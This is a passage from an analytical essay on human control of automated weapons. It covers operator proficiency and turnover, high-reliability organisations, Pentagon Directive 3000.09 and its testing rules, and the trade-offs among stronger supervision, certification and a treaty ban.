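This is about a week and a half of work for each crew and half a year for one instructor, though preparation might triple the instructor's time. These figures are guesses, but they would have to be far too low for time to be a good reason to skip the practice. Finding instructors who know the system well enough to write good cases is probably harder than finding the time.

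Keeping operators in the job matters more. Suppose an operator takes three years to become proficient, in line with the research Hawley cites, and the Army replaces them at a steady rate.

| Time in the job | Share of operators who are proficient | New operators needed each year per 100 posts |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 0% | 50 |
| 4 years | 25% | 25 |
| 6 years | 50% | 17 |

Longer tours produce more experts and leave fewer beginners to train. But they disadvantage officers whose careers depend on moving between jobs, and they also disadvantage units that want a share of good people.

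The military may be starting to move in this direction for drones. The Pentagon plans a new Autonomous Warfare Command, and a 30 November 2026 memo set a 4 December deadline for directing the services on career fields for robotics (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). A separate career field could let operators stay long enough to become experts, but it could also just give a new title to people who move on after two years. The command's stated mission is mostly to build and sustain unmanned systems quickly and cheaply.

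### High-reliability organisations

Some organisations do dangerous, complicated work for years with few serious accidents. Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe call them high-reliability organisations, and Hawley gives air traffic control, nuclear submarines and the flight decks of aircraft carriers as examples. Their members practise what he calls "intelligent wariness", which means paying attention to small irregularities before they grow. On a carrier's flight deck, even a very junior sailor who sees a danger can suspend operations without first asking a superior.

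Hawley wrote in 2017 that Patriot units did not qualify in 2003 and still did not. Two of the reasons were their unquestioning trust in the system and their rapid turnover of operators. He also doubts that a unit could fix this alone. People find it hard to stay wary when nothing happens, and several of the successful organisations had to build subcultures that often conflicted with the larger institution. For example, a battery commander who kept a good operator for six years would be working against the Army's career system.

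The idea has a weakness as practical advice. People usually recognise these organisations by their good records, so after an accident it is easy to say that the unit was never wary enough. Gettysburg was also protecting an aircraft carrier, a standard example of such an organisation, when it fired on jets returning to that carrier. The crew in the cruiser's combat information centre evidently had not adopted the careful habits of the flight deck. It seems better to copy particular practices, such as listing broken equipment in writing at each handover and letting anyone call "cease fire", and then check whether people use them.

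### What the rules require

The Pentagon first issued Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapons, in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered an update within 90 days and yearly reviews after that, to keep pace with advances in AI, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. In July Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* still described the update as pending. The deadline passed on 3 September, so a newer text may have changed some of the 2023 requirements.

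The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) sets out what the 2023 text demands:

- Testing: developers must show that a weapon works in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. It must keep to the time, area and other limits that its commander intended, or else stop or ask the operator. If its operating state changes, for example through machine learning, it must go through testing again.
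- Interface: trained operators must be able to understand it readily enough to make informed decisions.
- Training: operators and commanders must have adequate training and procedures that explain what the system can and cannot do, and the Pentagon must review these periodically.
- Approval: senior officials must approve covered systems before development and again before fielding. The deputy secretary of defense can waive this for an urgent military need.

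The directive also requires designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This requirement covers wider decisions about how, when, where and why to use the weapon, and does not mean that a person must approve every shot.

These are sensible requirements, and Patriot in 2003 would have struggled to meet several of them. But "adequate" and "appropriate" leave a lot to the judgment of the people applying them. Hawley says air defence had operated for about 20 years under a similar rule, "positive human control", which nobody clearly defined and had little effect. Officials were satisfied if there was "a warm body at the system's control station".

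The directive also misses some failures described in earlier sections. It does not require senior review for supervised systems that defend bases and ships against saturation attacks, which seem to include Patriot and Aegis. A weapon can pass every test when new and later go to sea with faulty IFF, as Gettysburg did. The directive also applies only to weapons, so it appears to leave out Maven, which just recommends targets. CSIS argues for treating the whole chain from finding a target to attacking it as a weapon system. The directive's testing rules would then cover the stage at which the Minab error went unnoticed.

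Outsiders can't easily check whether the Pentagon follows its own review process. In 2023, officials repeatedly declined to tell reporters which weapons had gone through it, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). Congress has since required annual reports on autonomous weapons through 2029, and notification of any waiver, but these go to lawmakers.

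It is also unclear how firmly the Pentagon still holds to the rule on human judgement. Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) says a January 2026 memo on AI "apparently removed" it, but in late March the Congressional Research Service still listed it as part of the directive. Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) worried that a quick rewrite of the rules would put American and allied troops at risk, and asked Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth how he would limit the danger if the new rules shortened testing. A Senate committee has drafted more detailed rules, but Congress may not pass them, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*.

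Britain's equivalent is Joint Service Publication 936. Its November 2024 version calls for "appropriate human oversight", as the Australian Army's professional journal The Cove notes. That phrase is as flexible as the American one, but the British document covers AI throughout defence, including software that only gives advice, so it would apply to a British counterpart of Maven. It also makes named senior officers responsible for the use of AI in their organisations, which should make people less likely to assume that someone else has checked.

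### Fewer independent testers

Testing rules depend on people who can tell a military service that its weapon is not ready. The Pentagon's office for operational testing, DOT&E, oversees trials that the services run. One of its directors warned that Patriot needed more expert operators than the Army was training. Its current director belongs to the working group that advises senior officials on autonomous weapons.

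In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office to cut its staff from more than 90 to 46 and stop using contractors. He said an internal review had found that much of the office's work was redundant or went beyond what the law required. The Pentagon expected to save more than $300 million a year and field weapons faster.

The cut to DOT&E did not end operational testing, because the services kept their own testers, and some duplication between them is plausible. But an independent second check is partly redundant by design, and DOT&E's value lies in the occasional report that a service would not have wanted written. Frequent updates to autonomous systems will give testers more to do. A smaller office will have to choose which systems to examine closely, and it could easily leave out the interaction between a system and its crew, because testing the machine alone is quicker.

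### Stronger human supervision

People who want stronger human supervision argue that a person can recognise circumstances the designers did not foresee, apply the law to them, and answer for the decision. They want operators to have the time, information and training to reject the machine's recommendations. International negotiators similarly call for "context appropriate human judgment and control" in a draft text, according to ThePrint.

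This is the most flexible remedy, and it suits decisions that can wait. A reviewer with two hours and a recent photograph could have saved the school in Minab. Review works badly when a missile arrives within a minute. Hawley spent years trying to improve the supervision of complex automated systems, yet he says that expecting it to be reliable is in many respects unreasonable. In September 2026, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not ensure control (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). AI leaves people less time to intervene, so supervision can weaken even if the approval step remains.

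### Certification for a bounded task

Mary Cummings, a robotics professor and former Navy fighter pilot, argues in *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* that people have the most meaningful control when they decide in advance which targets to attack and under what conditions. After that, in her view, stress and time pressure make a person in the loop a source of error. She cites the American fighter pilots who mistook two US Army helicopters for Iraqi ones in 1994 and killed all 26 people aboard. One investigation found 130 human errors behind that accident.

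Cummings wants a senior decision-maker to certify that the target is legitimate, and engineers to certify that the weapon can find and attack it better than a person could in similar circumstances. If a weapon met that standard, she thinks armed forces would be obliged to use it. She also wants the United States to stop protecting manufacturers from liability for battlefield accidents, so that they share the burden of proof.

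She thinks Tomahawk cruise missiles already meet the standard for fixed, well-mapped targets, but in 2019 she judged computer vision much too unreliable for moving ones. Computer vision has improved a great deal since then, and terminal guidance in Ukraine shows how useful it can be, so her judgement would need to be tested again on current systems. Even so, in 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the most advanced AI systems were "simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems*.

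Certifying a machine requires many trials. Suppose people make the wrong decision once in 1,000 cases. To be 95% confident that the machine does better, testers need about 3,000 trials without a mistake, since 0.999^3000 ≈ 0.05. If it makes one mistake, they need about 4,700 trials in total. They may have to start again after a software update, and the results apply only to conditions like those in the test. Testing on this scale is manageable for landing a drone but very hard for telling fighters from civilians.

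### Prohibition

Since 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross has recommended that states ban autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. It would allow other autonomous weapons with limits on their targets, how long and over what area they operate, and their use near civilians. People would also have to be able to supervise these weapons and switch them off in time.

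Human Rights Watch also wants a treaty. Its *Review of the 2023 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2023) accepts that the Pentagon is serious about having a process, but calls the directive an inadequate response to ethical, legal, security and accountability concerns. The organization's objection is partly about error, since it expects autonomous weapons to endanger civilians, and partly about whether a machine should decide to kill at all.

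The US government does not support a ban. It argued in a 2018 paper that automated targeting could strike military objectives more accurately and with less danger to civilians. Cummings also objects that a ban would reject weapons that already work, such as the Tomahawk. This objection is weaker than it seems, because a person chooses a Tomahawk's target in advance, while the Red Cross's proposal concerns weapons that select targets themselves after someone activates them.

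Support for a treaty grew during talks in March 2026. WILPF, a women's peace organisation, reported that the number of states willing to negotiate from the draft text rose from over 40 to over 70. The expert group running the talks adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September, according to a United Nations transcript. Stop Killer Robots (2026), a campaign coalition, urged states to agree on a negotiating mandate at a conference in November. Any decision there required consensus, so one opposing state could block it, though the campaign noted that states had other procedural options.

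### Which failures each remedy reaches

| Failure | Stronger supervision | Certification | Prohibition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patriot reports a missile that does not exist | Helps if the crew knows the mode and has time to check. | Tests with several batteries close together could expose the fault. | Leaves supervised missile defence in use, but limits could restrict automatic mode. |
| Gettysburg's IFF fails during a deployment | Helps if the watch knows about the fault. | Does little unless someone tests the ship again. | Does not apply, because the captain decided to fire. |
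| The Tor's crew misaligns it | Helps if headquarters compares its picture with the crew's. | Could require an alignment test before use. | Does not apply, because the operator decided to fire. |
| A database labels a school as a naval building | Helps if reviewers have time and recent images. | Does little if it covers only the missile, which hit the chosen building. | Does not apply, because people approved the target. |
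| A future drone chooses people to attack after losing its link | Fails, because nobody can intervene. | Helps only as far as the tests resemble the battlefield. | Prevents it if states comply. |

A ban would have prevented few of the accidents described so far, because in most of them a person chose to fire. Its supporters would reply that a ban is meant to stop these weapons before they become common, so past accidents are a poor test of it. Supervision would have helped in more of the accidents, but only under conditions the crews did not have. Certification is strongest where engineers can define the task narrowly, and it needs someone to keep checking the equipment and data afterwards.

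A force could combine much of this by certifying the machine for a narrow task, supervising its use and accepting a ban on weapons whose behavior it cannot predict. The sharpest disagreement would come if a machine proved better than soldiers at telling fighters from civilians. Cummings would then consider it wrong not to use the machine, while the Red Cross would still want it banned from targeting people. More test data would not settle that dispute, because the Red Cross also objects to letting a machine, however accurate, decide whom to target.
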